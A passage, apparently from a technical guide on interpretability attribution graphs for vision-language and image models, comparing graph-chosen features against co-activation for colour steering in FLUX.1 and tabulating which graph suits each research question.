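A simpler method might find the same features, which is also worth checking. *DifFRACT* tried to make FLUX.1 draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, by suppressing the feature for red and three others. Choosing those three from a graph gave the requested colour in 82% of images, while choosing the features most often active together with the one for red gave it in 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the simpler method's.

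### Choosing between the graphs

Which graph to build depends on where the unknown step lies. Sometimes the researcher needs to graph only the encoder, and a classifier trained on the image tokens can often show which part to examine. The table gives the smallest suitable graph for each question.

| Research question | Graph |
|---|---|
| Does the answer position read the image tokens or the question tokens, as Salazar and colleagues asked? | Language model only |
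| Why does the model answer "5" when a classifier finds the sixth finger in the image tokens? | Language model only |
| Where did the sixth finger disappear if the classifier cannot find it there? | Encoder and connector only |
| Why does a token over plain background contain "left"? | Encoder and connector only, with positions kept apart |
| Which encoder features led to a wrong colour in the answer? | Both networks, opened in two steps |
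| Which layers in either network contribute to a refusal? | Both networks, with whole heads and layers as nodes |
| Why does a text position attend to one image token and not another? | Language model with attention scores split into features, plus the encoder if the explanation ends at the image token |
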